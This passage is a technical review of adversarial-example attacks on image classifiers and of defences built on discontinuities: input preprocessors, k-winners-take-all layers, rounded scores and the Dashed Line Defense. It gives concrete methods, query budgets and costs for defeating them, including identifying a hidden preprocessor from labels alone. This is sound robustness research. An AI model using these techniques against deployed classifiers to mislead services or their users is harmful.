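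Image quilting rebuilds the input from a store of a million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, taken from clean training photographs. At each position on a grid, it uses either the patch most similar to the input or a random one of the ten most similar. It then joins overlapping patches along the least visible seams. The method was designed so that the output contains no pixel that an attacker has set directly. But the attacker still influences which patches are nearest, because quilting is rounding with a very large codebook whose entries are patches instead of colours.

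In the first experiments of Guo and colleagues, the attacker knew the network but not the preprocessor. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs classified 30–40% of adversarial examples correctly after total variation minimisation or quilting. When they also trained networks on transformed images and hid those networks from the attacker, their best defence stopped 90% of attacks. These figures measure how well perturbations made for one system work on another, not whether the defended system has adversarial examples of its own.

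Athalye and colleagues reproduced accuracies of over 60% for the strongest of these defences, with changes whose length was 1% of the image's length. They then attacked each defended system as a whole, using BPDA to treat the derivative of bit-depth reduction and JPEG as 1. For total variation minimisation and quilting, they also used EOT to average over the random choices. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and every attack produced a target class chosen in advance.

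### Preprocessors that move the image further

If BPDA works because g(x) ≈ x, a designer might try to break that condition. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) looked for random, non-differentiable preprocessors that greatly change the image without changing its label.

Their best design has two stages. The first is Feature Distillation, a form of JPEG compression with a quantisation table designed for neural networks instead of human vision. The second lays a grid over the image and stretches or squeezes each cell by a random amount, which drops some pixels and moves others. The root-mean-square difference between output and input is 0.19 per pixel value, compared with 0.07 for bit-depth reduction. A person can still recognise the scene, and the network kept 95% accuracy on 100 ImageNet photographs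 that it had classified correctly without the filter.

With the first design, an attacker using BPDA combined with EOT made the network predict a chosen target class for only 7% of the photographs. With a second design, which used random resizing and padding instead of the grid, the attacker succeeded on 9%. The same attack reduced the first design's accuracy to 58%, so the network mislabelled 42% of the photographs, mostly as something other than the target. Accuracy is the more relevant measure when errors of any kind matter.

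Qiu and colleagues then broke their own defence with a cruder attack. The attacker ignores the compression stage, uses EOT to compute an adversarial example for the grid stage alone, checks whether it also survives compression, and continues if it doesn't. This attack reached the target for 40% of photographs after 50 rounds and for 90% after 10,000, by which point accuracy was 8%. They considered it impractical because 10,000 rounds took nearly 20 hours. Applying Feature Distillation two or three times slowed the attack further, keeping its success rate below 70% after 10,000 rounds.

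A slow attack is weak evidence of robustness, though. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defence gains nothing by only making adversarial examples take longer to compute. An attacker can also try a more direct attack with BPDA, which doesn't require a derivative of 1, only a smooth substitute that roughly follows the preprocessor. Once the random amounts are fixed, stretching a grid moves pixels to known places, so the attacker can compute exact gradients through that stage. Only the compression stage needs a substitute, and its output stays roughly the same as its input. Violating g(x) ≈ x for the preprocessor as a whole therefore blocks the crudest version of BPDA, but not necessarily other versions.

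### Estimating the slope from scores

A score-based attacker needs no substitute for the preprocessor, because every query passes through the real one. If the attacker sends random probes with a spread of 0.031 per pixel value through the 3-bit filter and reads exact margins, the staircase calculation given earlier shows how rounding affects the estimates. The average measured slope for each pixel value has the correct sign and is between 0.27 and 1.8 times the true slope, depending on where the value sits between two edges.

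Rounding adds noise because a typical probe now moves about 18% of the values by a full 0.143 instead of moving all of them slightly. If the network is linear, this multiplies both the variance of the measured margins and the number of queries needed for an equally good estimate by about 3.6. With probes a tenth as long, the factor is 36. The filter would nearly stop ZOO at its usual probe radius of 0.0001, because only about one pair of queries in 700 lands on opposite sides of a rounding edge, and that pair gives a slope estimate 700 times too steep. Such a filter can therefore look like a strong defence when the attack used to test it was poorly chosen.

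Uesato and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on ImageNet with JPEG compression at quality 75 and a perturbation budget of 2/255. When they made adversarial examples on the undefended network and then compressed them, the defended system classified 15% correctly, compared with 0% for the undefended network. Accuracy fell to 0% when they instead estimated gradients of the whole system with SPSA. This is direct evidence that a discontinuous preprocessor need not block gradient estimation. It is weaker evidence about how many queries the estimation needs, because the SPSA attacks in that work could use very many.

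An attacker can also avoid the jumps by training a substitute model on the defended system's outputs. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences this way in *Beware the Black-Box*, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the original training images, relabelled by the defended system. They then used six white-box methods to compute adversarial examples on the substitute, and compared the defended system's accuracy on those examples with that of an undefended network.

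Three of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested apply a fixed transformation to the input. They are Feature Distillation, ComDefend and a defence that combines several transformed copies by vote. ComDefend uses one network to compress each pixel from 24 bits to 12 and a second to restore it. Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 percentage points, so at least one of these three was among them. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that estimate gradients from queries, because earlier work had found that a little randomness defeats them. That reason doesn't apply to a fixed transformation, which always gives the same output for the same image.

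### Labels and unknown preprocessors

Preprocessors hinder attackers more if they see only the predicted labels. Nearly every deployed classifier uses some preprocessing, because it must crop or resize the images it receives, and ordinary image files already round pixel values to 8 bits. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured how much preprocessing weakens attacks that ignore it.

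If the preprocessor turns two of a label-only attacker's probes into the same output, both receive the same label and the second query gives no new information. Suppose the values in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph all lie exactly on the levels of a 4-bit filter. If a probe shifts every value up or down by the same amount, the filter removes the change completely until its ℓ2 length reaches about 13. On the undefended network in this study, a complete adversarial perturbation had an average length of only 3.6. The values in real photographs are spread throughout each step, so a probe does move some of them to a new level, but the attacker doesn't know which ones and attributes any change of label equally to all the values.

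The aware attack corrects this in three ways:

- It applies the preprocessor to each probe before sending it, and attributes the returned label to the change that survived instead of the change the attacker first drew.
- It converts the resulting gradient estimate back to the original image with a smooth substitute for the preprocessor, much as BPDA does.
- It searches for the smallest change to the original image that still produces an error after preprocessing.

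Sitawarin and colleagues tuned each attack's settings and gave it 5,000 queries per image. They report the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations each attack found, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The table shows results for untargeted HopSkipJump on a ResNet-18.

| Preprocessor | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
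| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Round to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Round to 6 bits | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Nearest-pixel resizing, the most effective obstacle in the table, is continuous. It keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest, so a small change to the input always causes a small change or none in the output. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the perturbation over all the pixels, making it about √21, or 4.6, times as long as necessary, which matches the measured increase from 3.6 to 16.5. (With HopSkipJump's default settings, the increase was more than sevenfold.) The preprocessor slows these attacks by discarding information, which it may do whether or not it is discontinuous.

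For 4-bit rounding and JPEG, the aware attack needed a smaller change than it did on the undefended network. This is probably partly because, as shown above, an attacker can push values just past an edge and the rounding step then enlarges the change. Coarse filters may also move clean images closer to a decision boundary.

Knowing the preprocessor offset less of its effect in targeted attacks. With 4-bit rounding, the best aware attack needed perturbations with an average length of 28.8 to reach a chosen class, compared with 56.4 for the unaware version and 19.1 with no filter. Rounding therefore still hinders a label-only attacker in harder tasks, at least with 5,000 queries. Combinations of preprocessors also resisted aware attacks better. When the system resized, cropped and then compressed each image, awareness reduced the length from 283 to 154. Against one learned compressor, the untargeted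 figure fell only from 25.1 to 15.8.

Longer probes recovered much of the loss without knowledge of the filter. HopSkipJump has a setting, γ, that scales both the probe radius and the tolerance of its bisection. At the default, the radius is less than a ten-thousandth of the current distance from the original image, far too short to cross 4-bit steps. Raising γ from 10 to 100,000 cut the average perturbation from 32.3 to 9.7. In targeted attacks on resizing and JPEG, more queries didn't close the remaining gap between the unaware and aware attacks, and progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries.

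In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) had already built a label-only attack that accounts for resizing, and found that most defences for the resizing step were ineffective against it. Sitawarin and colleagues adapted that attack to other preprocessors. On 4-bit rounding, its perturbations had an average length of 6.4, between those of the unaware and aware attacks.

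Keeping the preprocessor secret offers little protection, because an attacker can identify a common one from labels alone. The attacker finds two images that differ by one level in a single pixel value yet receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change to this pair tends to give both images the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in ways that preprocessor would erase. Both labels stay unchanged if the guess is right, and at least one is likely to change if it is wrong.

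Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public ImageNet classifiers from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 632 for an arbitrary resizing method, or 49 when they considered only common resizing methods. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, 70 queries would have cost 17 cents. The attacker has to identify a preprocessor only once and can then use the answer for every later image. The method works only if the true preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses, so an unusual design would take longer to find.

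## Discontinuities inside the network

An attacker can easily substitute a smooth function for a preprocessor that rounds or compresses an image, because the preprocessor's output stays close to its input. To avoid this weakness, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, put discontinuities in the network's layers, packed so densely that almost any change to the image crosses some of them. They argued that this leaves the gradient undefined rather than hiding it, as earlier defences had done.

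### How k-winners-take-all works

Between its layers, a neural network applies an activation function to the numbers it passes on. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) looks at all the outputs of a layer together, keeps the k largest and replaces the rest with zero:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise.

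Layers differ in size, so the designer sets a sparsity ratio γ instead of k. A layer with N outputs then keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them. Xiao and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.1 or 0.2.

If a layer with k = 1 has three neurons with outputs 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20, the activation passes on (1.00, 0, 0). A next layer that weights the three values by 2, −3 and 1 then computes 2.00. If a tiny change to the image moves the outputs to 0.99, 1.00 and 0.20, the second output becomes the largest, so the activation passes on (0, 1.00, 0) and the next layer computes −3.00. With ReLU, the same change would move the result only from −0.77 to −0.82.

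ReLU also switches neurons off, but only as their output reaches zero, so this causes no jump. Under k-WTA, one neuron replaces another in the top k at a value well above zero. The resulting jump is roughly that value times the difference between the two neurons' outgoing weights. A smaller γ raises the value at which neurons swap, which makes the jumps larger.

As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, the network's scores are a linear function of the image. When the winners change, the network switches to another linear function, and the scores can jump. The network is therefore piecewise continuous, like the sawtooth, but it has thousands of input dimensions and its pattern of jumps depends on the trained weights.

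### Dense jumps in a trainable network

How small are the linear pieces? Xiao and colleagues prove a theorem about a single layer with m inputs, l neurons, random weights and no constant terms. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number doesn't change which neurons win, so they measure only the part of a change at right angles to the input x. Suppose the squared length of that part is at least β times the squared length of x. If

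l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for some constant C, the winners change with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. A wider layer therefore guarantees a change of winners for a smaller change of input.

The guarantee needs a very wide layer. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, and changing every pixel value by 0.031 gives a change of length 1.7, so β is about 0.003. With γ = 0.1 and C = 1, the layer would need around 150 million neurons, but the widest layer of a common ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536 outputs. The theorem explains the tendency, but the density of jumps in a trained network has to be measured.

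Such a network can still be trained, even though training also follows a gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights. A second theorem helps explain why. If a layer is wide enough and no two training images are multiples of each other, then with high probability no neuron wins for more than one image. The weights that matter for one image could then change with almost no effect on the others. In practice the sets of winners overlap somewhat, but a small update to the weights changes the winners for only a few images. Because the training loss sums over all the images, the resulting jumps barely affect the total. Training converges slowly when γ is below 0.2, so for these values Xiao and colleagues start with a larger γ and lower it in small steps, making two passes through the data after each.

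The same reasoning can help an attacker, who can add up the losses at many random points around one image instead of the losses on many training images. Dense jumps make this easier because every probe crosses many of them, and their effects can partly cancel. Neither theorem limits the slope that remains after this averaging.

Xiao and colleagues considered an attacker who approximates the gradient, but they knew of no smooth function that could stand in for k-WTA in a BPDA attack. Even if one existed, they argued, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up until any attack based on estimated gradients failed. This is a reasonable objection to replacing the layers one by one, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who queries the complete network, because that attacker approximates no layer and has no such errors to accumulate.

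### The original evaluation

Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA against four white-box attacks, including projected gradient descent, and one black-box attack, which transferred adversarial examples from an unrelated network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Training | Activation | Clean images | Strongest white-box attack | Transfer attack |
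|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

They also tried what they called the strongest black-box attack, transferring adversarial examples from independently trained copies of the target. White-box attacks still did more damage. They took this as a sign that k-WTA networks don't mask gradients, since masking often makes transfer attacks stronger than white-box ones.

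Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, disagreed about the strength of transfer attacks. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside when trained from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had run no score-based or label-only attack, which Tramèr and colleagues considered the most serious gap. The white-box attacks also ran for only 20 to 40 steps and started only once per image, although repeated starts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

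### From a thought experiment to an attack

Tramèr and colleagues began with a thought experiment about the assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones. If the logits of any undefended network are rounded extremely finely, every exact gradient becomes zero or undefined, so a simple gradient attack fails, but comparing the scores of two nearby images works as well as before. For the airplane image, rounding each logit to the nearest 0.001 changes the margin by at most 0.001, while random probes at a radius of 0.031 typically change it by 0.034.

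Fine rounding is an easy case, though, because the rounded scores stay close to those of a smooth network. A k-WTA network is not a rounded version of a smooth network, and its scores can jump by large amounts. Tramèr and colleagues therefore had to test whether its scores follow any trend. They used the ResNet-18 models that Xiao and colleagues had released, with γ = 0.1 and a budget of 8/255.

First they ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly and showed no steady progress. The attack did find some adversarial examples, but apparently by chance, when a step landed on a piece where the network was wrong. They therefore suspected that the jumps might even create adversarial examples in regions where an ordinary network would be correct and confident.

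Next they plotted the margin along a random direction from a clean image, changing the input by at most 0.1%. Even within that range, the margin repeatedly stayed roughly level and then jumped to a new value. The gradient on each plateau was correct only for that plateau. If 0.1% refers to the full range of pixel values, the attacker's budget is about 30 times the range plotted, so a probe at that distance crosses many plateaus.

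The final attack used such probes. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average local gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value. The accuracy of the ordinary network fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained network from 50.0% to 0.16%. (They quote 50.0% for the second network, slightly below the 50.7% in the 2019 version of the original work.)

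The second result is worse than having no defence, since adversarial training with ReLU had kept 43.6% in the original tests. As with thermometer encoding, training against a weak attack leaves the network unable to resist stronger ones.

Low-precision arithmetic can also introduce discontinuities inside a network. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including EMPIR, which combines several low-precision networks. They list EMPIR among the cases where it helped to target the most important parts of the defence and to try several ways of optimising the loss.

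### Queries or exact gradients

Whether a black-box attacker could have carried out the k-WTA attack depends on a detail that Tramèr and colleagues describe in two ways. Their text proposes a black-box attack that queries the model and estimates gradients from finite differences. Their printed formula, however, is

g(x) = (2/σM) Σ [∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)],

where M is 20,000 and σ is the standard deviation of the random changes δ. This is an average of exact gradients, which only someone with the network's parameters can compute. An attacker with query access would instead use the NES estimate described earlier, with 10,000 pairs of queries per step.

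Later authors have read the passage in different ways. Mahmood and colleagues treat the attack as white-box and write that nobody had followed up the idea of a query attack on k-WTA. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, identify it as NES, which uses only scores. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the software library secml-torch, includes an adapted version of the attack that estimates the gradient from queries.

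The description more likely refers to finite differences than to an average of exact gradients. The printed formula divides by σ, which converts a difference in loss into a slope but has no purpose in an average of gradients. Tramèr and colleagues had also concluded that exact gradients fail because they ignore the jumps between plateaus, and averaging exact gradients would ignore the jumps too. The description is still inconsistent, so the best evidence on black-box attackers comes from later tests whose method is clear.

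### How many queries the attack needs

If each of the 20,000 perturbations per step takes one query, 100 steps take two million queries per image, which would cost about $4,800 at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries could complete half of one step, or 100 steps with 100 perturbations each.

Tramèr and colleagues used two million queries in one successful attack. They were testing whether the defence was robust and had no reason to save queries, so this figure is not a minimum. On a smooth, nearly linear loss, 10,000 pairs of queries would give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the true gradient, which is far more accurate than an attack on an undefended network needs.

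Jumps make each probe less informative. If a random probe typically changes the underlying trend by s, and the jumps add unrelated errors of typical size ν, the attacker needs about 1 + ν²/s² times as many probes for an equally good estimate. When ν is ten times s, the attacker needs about 100 times as many. Dense jumps can therefore protect a network against an attacker with a small query budget, even when they don't stop one with a large budget.

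Averaging over fewer points has also worked. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, averaged the loss over 2,000 random points instead of 20,000 and tested 100 images at a budget of 8/255. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 67% for an ordinary attack. Two stronger gradient attacks that adjust their step size automatically but don't average reduced it to 35% and 28%.

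Part of that improvement came from a programming fix. The ordinary attack returned the last image it reached, even when an earlier step had produced an adversarial example, which happened on 23% of the images. On a loss this uneven, the next step can easily undo an adversarial example, so the attack has to keep the best image it has found. In the secml-torch tutorial, that change alone reduced accuracy from 100% to 60%, and estimating the gradient from 300 samples per step reduced it to 20%. The tutorial used only five images, so these percentages are very rough.

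The clearest results for black-box attackers come from Yao and colleagues, who built a program that searches for the best attack on a given defence. The attacks it can choose from include white-box attacks, NES and Square Attack. They compared the program on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Training of the k-WTA network | Budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the attacks found | Type of attack found |
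|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | White-box |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | White-box |
| Adversarial, longer search | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | NES |
| Adversarial, NES excluded | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | Square Attack |

At 8/255, the program selected Square Attack three times in a row, with different loss functions, although white-box attacks were available. Each run allowed at most three restarts of 8,000 queries, so the sequence used no more than 72,000 queries per image, less than 4% of two million. Random search suits this network because it doesn't measure slope and can use a jump that lowers the margin, whereas the same jump adds noise to a gradient estimate.

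At half that budget, the adversarially trained network was much harder to attack. When each attack had one second per image, the search did barely better than AutoAttack. With 30 seconds, it found an NES attack that cut accuracy from 63.56% to 17.70%. The program allowed NES 400 to 4,000 samples per step and 20 to 80 steps, for a total of 8,000 to 320,000 samples per image, or twice as many queries if each sample is a pair. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries could not have run even the smallest of these attacks.

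## Discontinuous transformations of the scores

Where jumps fall inside a network depends on what it has learned, so its designer can't choose their positions exactly. Transforming the scores lets the designer put jumps anywhere without changing any labels. The simplest such transformation is to return fewer digits.

### Rounding the returned scores

Many services return probabilities, and how much information rounding removes from them depends on how confident the classifier is. With two classes, a small change in the margin changes the winning probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The table applies this to the airplane network, where a random probe with a radius of 0.031 typically moves the margin by 0.034. The last column gives the number of decimals at which such a probe moves the unrounded probability by about half a rounding step or more, which is enough to estimate the average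 slope nearly exactly.

| True margin | Winning probability | Change from a typical probe | Decimals the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.846 | 0.0045 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.00023 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000016 | 6 |

If the service returns whole percentages, an attack on the first image works almost as well as before. An attack on the second starts in a region where every short probe returns 99%. The returned figure doesn't drop to 98% until the true margin falls to about 4.2, and a search that keeps only visible improvements won't reach that point in small steps. The attacker then needs a better first guess, for example from a substitute model, or has to start from a misclassified image, as label-only attacks do.

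Evidence on score rounding comes mostly from two related problems. One is biometric face matching, where a system compares a submitted face with a stored one and returns a match score. An attacker can run a random search on that score to produce a picture that resembles the stored face. The BioAPI standard specifies rounded match scores to prevent this. Adler showed that a modified attack still works when each rounding step corresponds to a 10% change in match confidence. The attacker adds noise to one part of the image until the score sits just below a rounding edge, then tests changes to another part. As in the staircase calculation, even very short probes are informative at an edge.

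The other problem is model extraction, in which an attacker recovers a network's internal parameters from its outputs. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja studied an attack that compares outputs at points about a hundred-thousandth apart (*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*). The attack succeeded in 8 of 9 trials on small networks with unrounded output. It failed in all 9 when the output was rounded to 32 bits, in steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the rounding changed the output by only about one part in ten billion.

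Noman and colleagues then designed an attack with long probes. The attacker queries two points at a distance R on either side of x, counts the rounding steps between the two answers, and computes

slope ≈ (steps crossed) × s / 2R,

where s is the size of one step. The error is at most s/2R, so longer probes give a better estimate as long as the network is straight between the two points. The attacker quadruples R until the answers are 64 steps apart, which keeps the error below about 1.5%, and uses a query at the midpoint to check for a bend.

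This attack succeeded in 5 of 6 trials at 18 bits but only 1 of 6 at 16 bits. At 16 bits, a probe long enough to cross enough steps usually ran past the end of a linear piece of the network. More queries didn't help; on a wider network, the attacker used 31.5 million queries at 16 bits and still failed.

Noman and colleagues conclude that 8-bit output is safe and reduces the accuracy of the returned values by about 0.1%. Their own results leave some doubt, because in a single trial on a network with one more layer, the attack recovered a copy with an average error of about 11% at 8 bits. Finding adversarial examples also requires much less precision than copying parameters, since very rough gradient estimates are enough. Rounding would probably have to be considerably coarser to stop adversarial-example attacks.

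### The Dashed Line Defense

The Dashed Line Defense returns precise but misleading margins, rather than withholding information as rounding does. The reversing search had succeeded against AAA because AAA's smooth stretches were long, so Fu and colleagues made the stretches very short and alternated their slopes between the right and wrong directions.

It has three settings: the interval length τ, a number h between 0 and 1, and a set S of fractions. Let B = τ⌊L/τ⌋ be the lower edge of the interval that contains the true margin L, and let r = (L − B)/τ be the fraction of the interval that lies below L. The service returns

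D(L) = B + τ[h + (1 − h)r] if r is in S (upper branch),

D(L) = B + τh(1 − r) otherwise (lower branch).

At the bottom of an interval, both branches start at B + hτ. As the true margin grows, the upper branch rises to B + τ and the lower one falls to B, so together they look like a "less than" sign. In the main experiments, τ is 6, h is 0.3 and S consists of the stretches from 0 to 0.02, 0.04 to 0.06 and so on up to 0.98. The service therefore switches branches every 0.12 units of true margin. It produces the new margin by changing only the winning class's score.

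The following four margins show how a search gets trapped.

| True margin | r | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.333 | Upper | 9.20 |
| 7.9 | 0.317 | Lower | 7.23 |
| 6.2 | 0.033 | Lower | 7.74 |
| 5.9 | 0.983 | Lower | 0.03 |

An attacker at a true margin of 8.0 accepts a proposal at 7.9 because the returned margin falls by almost 2. But every true margin between 7.9 and 6 returns more than 7.23. The attacker therefore rejects an image at 6.2, although it is much closer to an error, and keeps rejecting such improvements until a proposal reaches the next interval. If one gets as far as 5.9, the returned margin drops to 0.03. This point is even harder to leave. No true margin between 5.9 and 0 returns less than 0.03, so a single proposal would have to cover the whole remaining distance.

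Switching direction doesn't help the attacker much. An attacker at 7.9 who tries to raise the returned margin lowers the true margin while the proposals stay on the lower branch. But within an interval, every value on the upper branch is higher than every value on the lower branch, so the search soon accepts a proposal on the upper branch. There, raising the returned margin also raises the true one.

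The returned margin is always within τ of the true one, but the confidence can still change a lot. With two classes, a true margin of 5.9 (99.7% confidence) is returned as 0.03 (50.7%), and an image right at the decision boundary gets a margin of 1.8 (86%). An honest user who sends doubtful cases for human review could therefore pick the wrong ones. Fu and colleagues don't measure calibration, which Chen and colleagues had built into AAA.

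### What the theorems assume

Both theorems concern a random version of the defence that ignores S and picks the upper branch with probability p at every query. They share three assumptions:

- The class scores change only slightly when an image within the perturbation budget moves a short distance.
- No proposal moves the image further than that distance. Together with the first assumption, this means that one proposal changes the true margin by less than some amount c.
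- The true margin of the original image is at least τ.

The first theorem covers a search that accepts only lower returned margins. Even with unlimited queries, its probability of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋.

In the proof, the search must accept at least ⌊(τ − c)/c⌋ intermediate images to get from τ to below c in steps smaller than c. Each of these images lands on the lower branch with probability 1 − p, and the search ends if one does.

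With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, there are 11 images in between, and the bound is 1 in 2,048, or about 0.05%. In the experiments, the standard Square Attack succeeded on 27.7% of the images for WideResNet-50, more than 500 times the bound, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for these settings.

The limit on c is the most likely one. Square Attack starts with large patches, which cover 5% of the image in the settings that Dashtbani and colleagues list. On a 224-by-224 photograph, that is a square about 50 pixels wide, with every value in it at the edge of the budget. Such a patch could easily change the margin by more than 0.5. The bound rises to 3% if c is 1 and to 25% if c is 2, and the theorem guarantees nothing if c is above 3. Fu and colleagues argue that the robustness assumption is reasonable because methods exist to verify it, but they don't give a value of c for any of their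 three networks.

Many images may also start with a margin below τ. The airplane image starts with a margin of 1.7, which requires only two intermediate images at c = 0.5, so the corresponding bound is 25%.

The coin toss is also an approximation, because in the real defence the true margin determines the branch. Fu and colleagues checked that the share of ImageNet predictions on the upper branch matches the size of S, for example 49.93% when S covers half the interval, but this doesn't show that successive images in an attack get independent branches. If every proposal changed the margin by less than 0.12, the search could never jump over a wrong-way stretch, and the fixed pattern would trap it more reliably than a coin toss would. The approximation can therefore understate the defence's strength as well as overstate it.

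The second theorem concerns the search that reverses direction. It gives a lower limit on the expected number of reversals,

2⌊(τ − 2c)/c⌋ p(1 − p).

For the same numbers, this is 5 reversals. In the experiments, the attacker reverses after 23 failed proposals, so 5 reversals use about 115 of the 2,500 available queries. The theorem shows that the defence causes some delay, but the evidence that it stops the reversing search is experimental.

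### The ImageNet experiment

Fu and colleagues tested the defence in the same experiment as AAA, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 2,500 queries. Square Attack again used four tactics: standard, reversing, exploring (which accepts half of all worse proposals) and simulated annealing. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack without and with the defence.

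| Tactic | WideResNet-50, none | With defence | RegNet-Y, none | With defence | MaxViT-T, none | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 72.3 | 3.1 | 76.4 | 15.1 | 91.0 |
| Reversing | 5.9 | 71.9 | 6.9 | 77.7 | 39.1 | 90.9 |
| Exploring | 36.4 | 64.8 | 32.4 | 69.4 | 56.7 | 84.2 |
| Annealing | 58.1 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 78.0 | 81.4 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the defence. Two searches that nearly always succeed on the undefended WideResNet-50 fail on about 72% of images when it is defended. Reversing, which had cut AAA-linear to 22.2%, gains almost nothing here. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence, or who expects AAA, would mostly fail.

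Annealing is a poor attack, although Fu and colleagues treat its row as the worst case because it contains the lowest accuracy for their defence. It leaves the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, whereas the standard search leaves 1.6%. Annealing is weak because of its settings. It accepts a proposal that raises the returned margin by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per step. At the start, it accepts a rise of 2 units 92% of the time. T takes more than 1,000 steps to fall to 1, and it goes back to 25 whenever 20 proposals in a row fail. The search therefore moves almost at random for much of its budget and hardly uses the scores.

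A score transformation has little effect on an attack that doesn't use scores, so the defended and undefended networks have similar accuracy. The 60.9% therefore mostly reflects how rarely an almost unguided search finds an error in this network. The pattern was the same in a second set of experiments, with an ℓ2 budget of 10 and 1,500 queries. Under annealing, WideResNet-50 kept 69.8% without the defence and 70.6% with it, and MaxViT-T kept 81.6% without it and 81.5% with it. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and with 1,000 images the sampling error of a single figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so these small differences mean little.

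Their own figures contradict their description of the annealing result as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Against annealing, a defender would do slightly better with AAA-linear on all three networks, at 61.9%, 68.5% and 82.2%. The experiment does show that, of the defences tested, the Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result across the tactics tested. That ranking depends on which tactics were included, and none was an attack designed around the formula for D.

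Fu and colleagues also tested no gradient-estimation attacks. They left out Bandits and SignHunter because both were too weak in early tests to give meaningful results. Choosing attacks this way is reasonable for an undefended network, but the ranking can change when a defence is designed to trap random search.

Their tests of the settings support the same conclusion. With a larger budget of 0.07, the defence worked well until S covered more than 90% of each interval, and the reversing search became effective only when S covered less than 1.5%. Longer stretches made the defence behave more like AAA, slightly stronger against the standard search but much weaker against the reversing one. Larger values of τ strengthened the defence but increased distortion. All these results are for random search, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who averages over many probes.

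### Averaging across the branches

An attacker whose probes cross several of the short stretches sees a mixture of the two branches. If S covers a share p of the interval, the average slope inside it is

p(1 − h) − (1 − p)h = p − h.

With the default settings, this slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. It is much smaller than the true slope of 1 but has the right sign, and the jumps between intervals also follow the trend. On average, the returned margin therefore leads the attacker in the right direction everywhere. AAA-linear, by contrast, has a slope of −1 throughout each interval.

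To detect this average slope at every point, the probes have to move the true margin by about 0.14. For the airplane image, ordinary random probes at a radius of 0.031 move it by only 0.034. If slopes were equal within each 4-by-4 tile, probes built from such tiles would move it by about 0.14 at the same radius.

The bigger obstacle is noise. At a true margin of 1.7, the upper branch returns about 3.0 and the lower one about 1.3, so each returned value differs from their mean by about 0.85, while the trend contributes only 0.03. By the formula given earlier for jumps in k-WTA networks, the attacker needs roughly 1,000 times as many probes as with exact margins. Probes that move the margin by a full unit reduce this factor to about 20, if the network is still nearly linear over that distance.

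The defence can therefore make a gradient-estimation attack need many more queries, but it doesn't steer the attack in the wrong direction. A designer could change that by letting S cover a smaller share of the interval than h, so that p − h becomes negative. The interval would then resemble AAA-linear to an attacker with long probes, who could respond by reversing direction.

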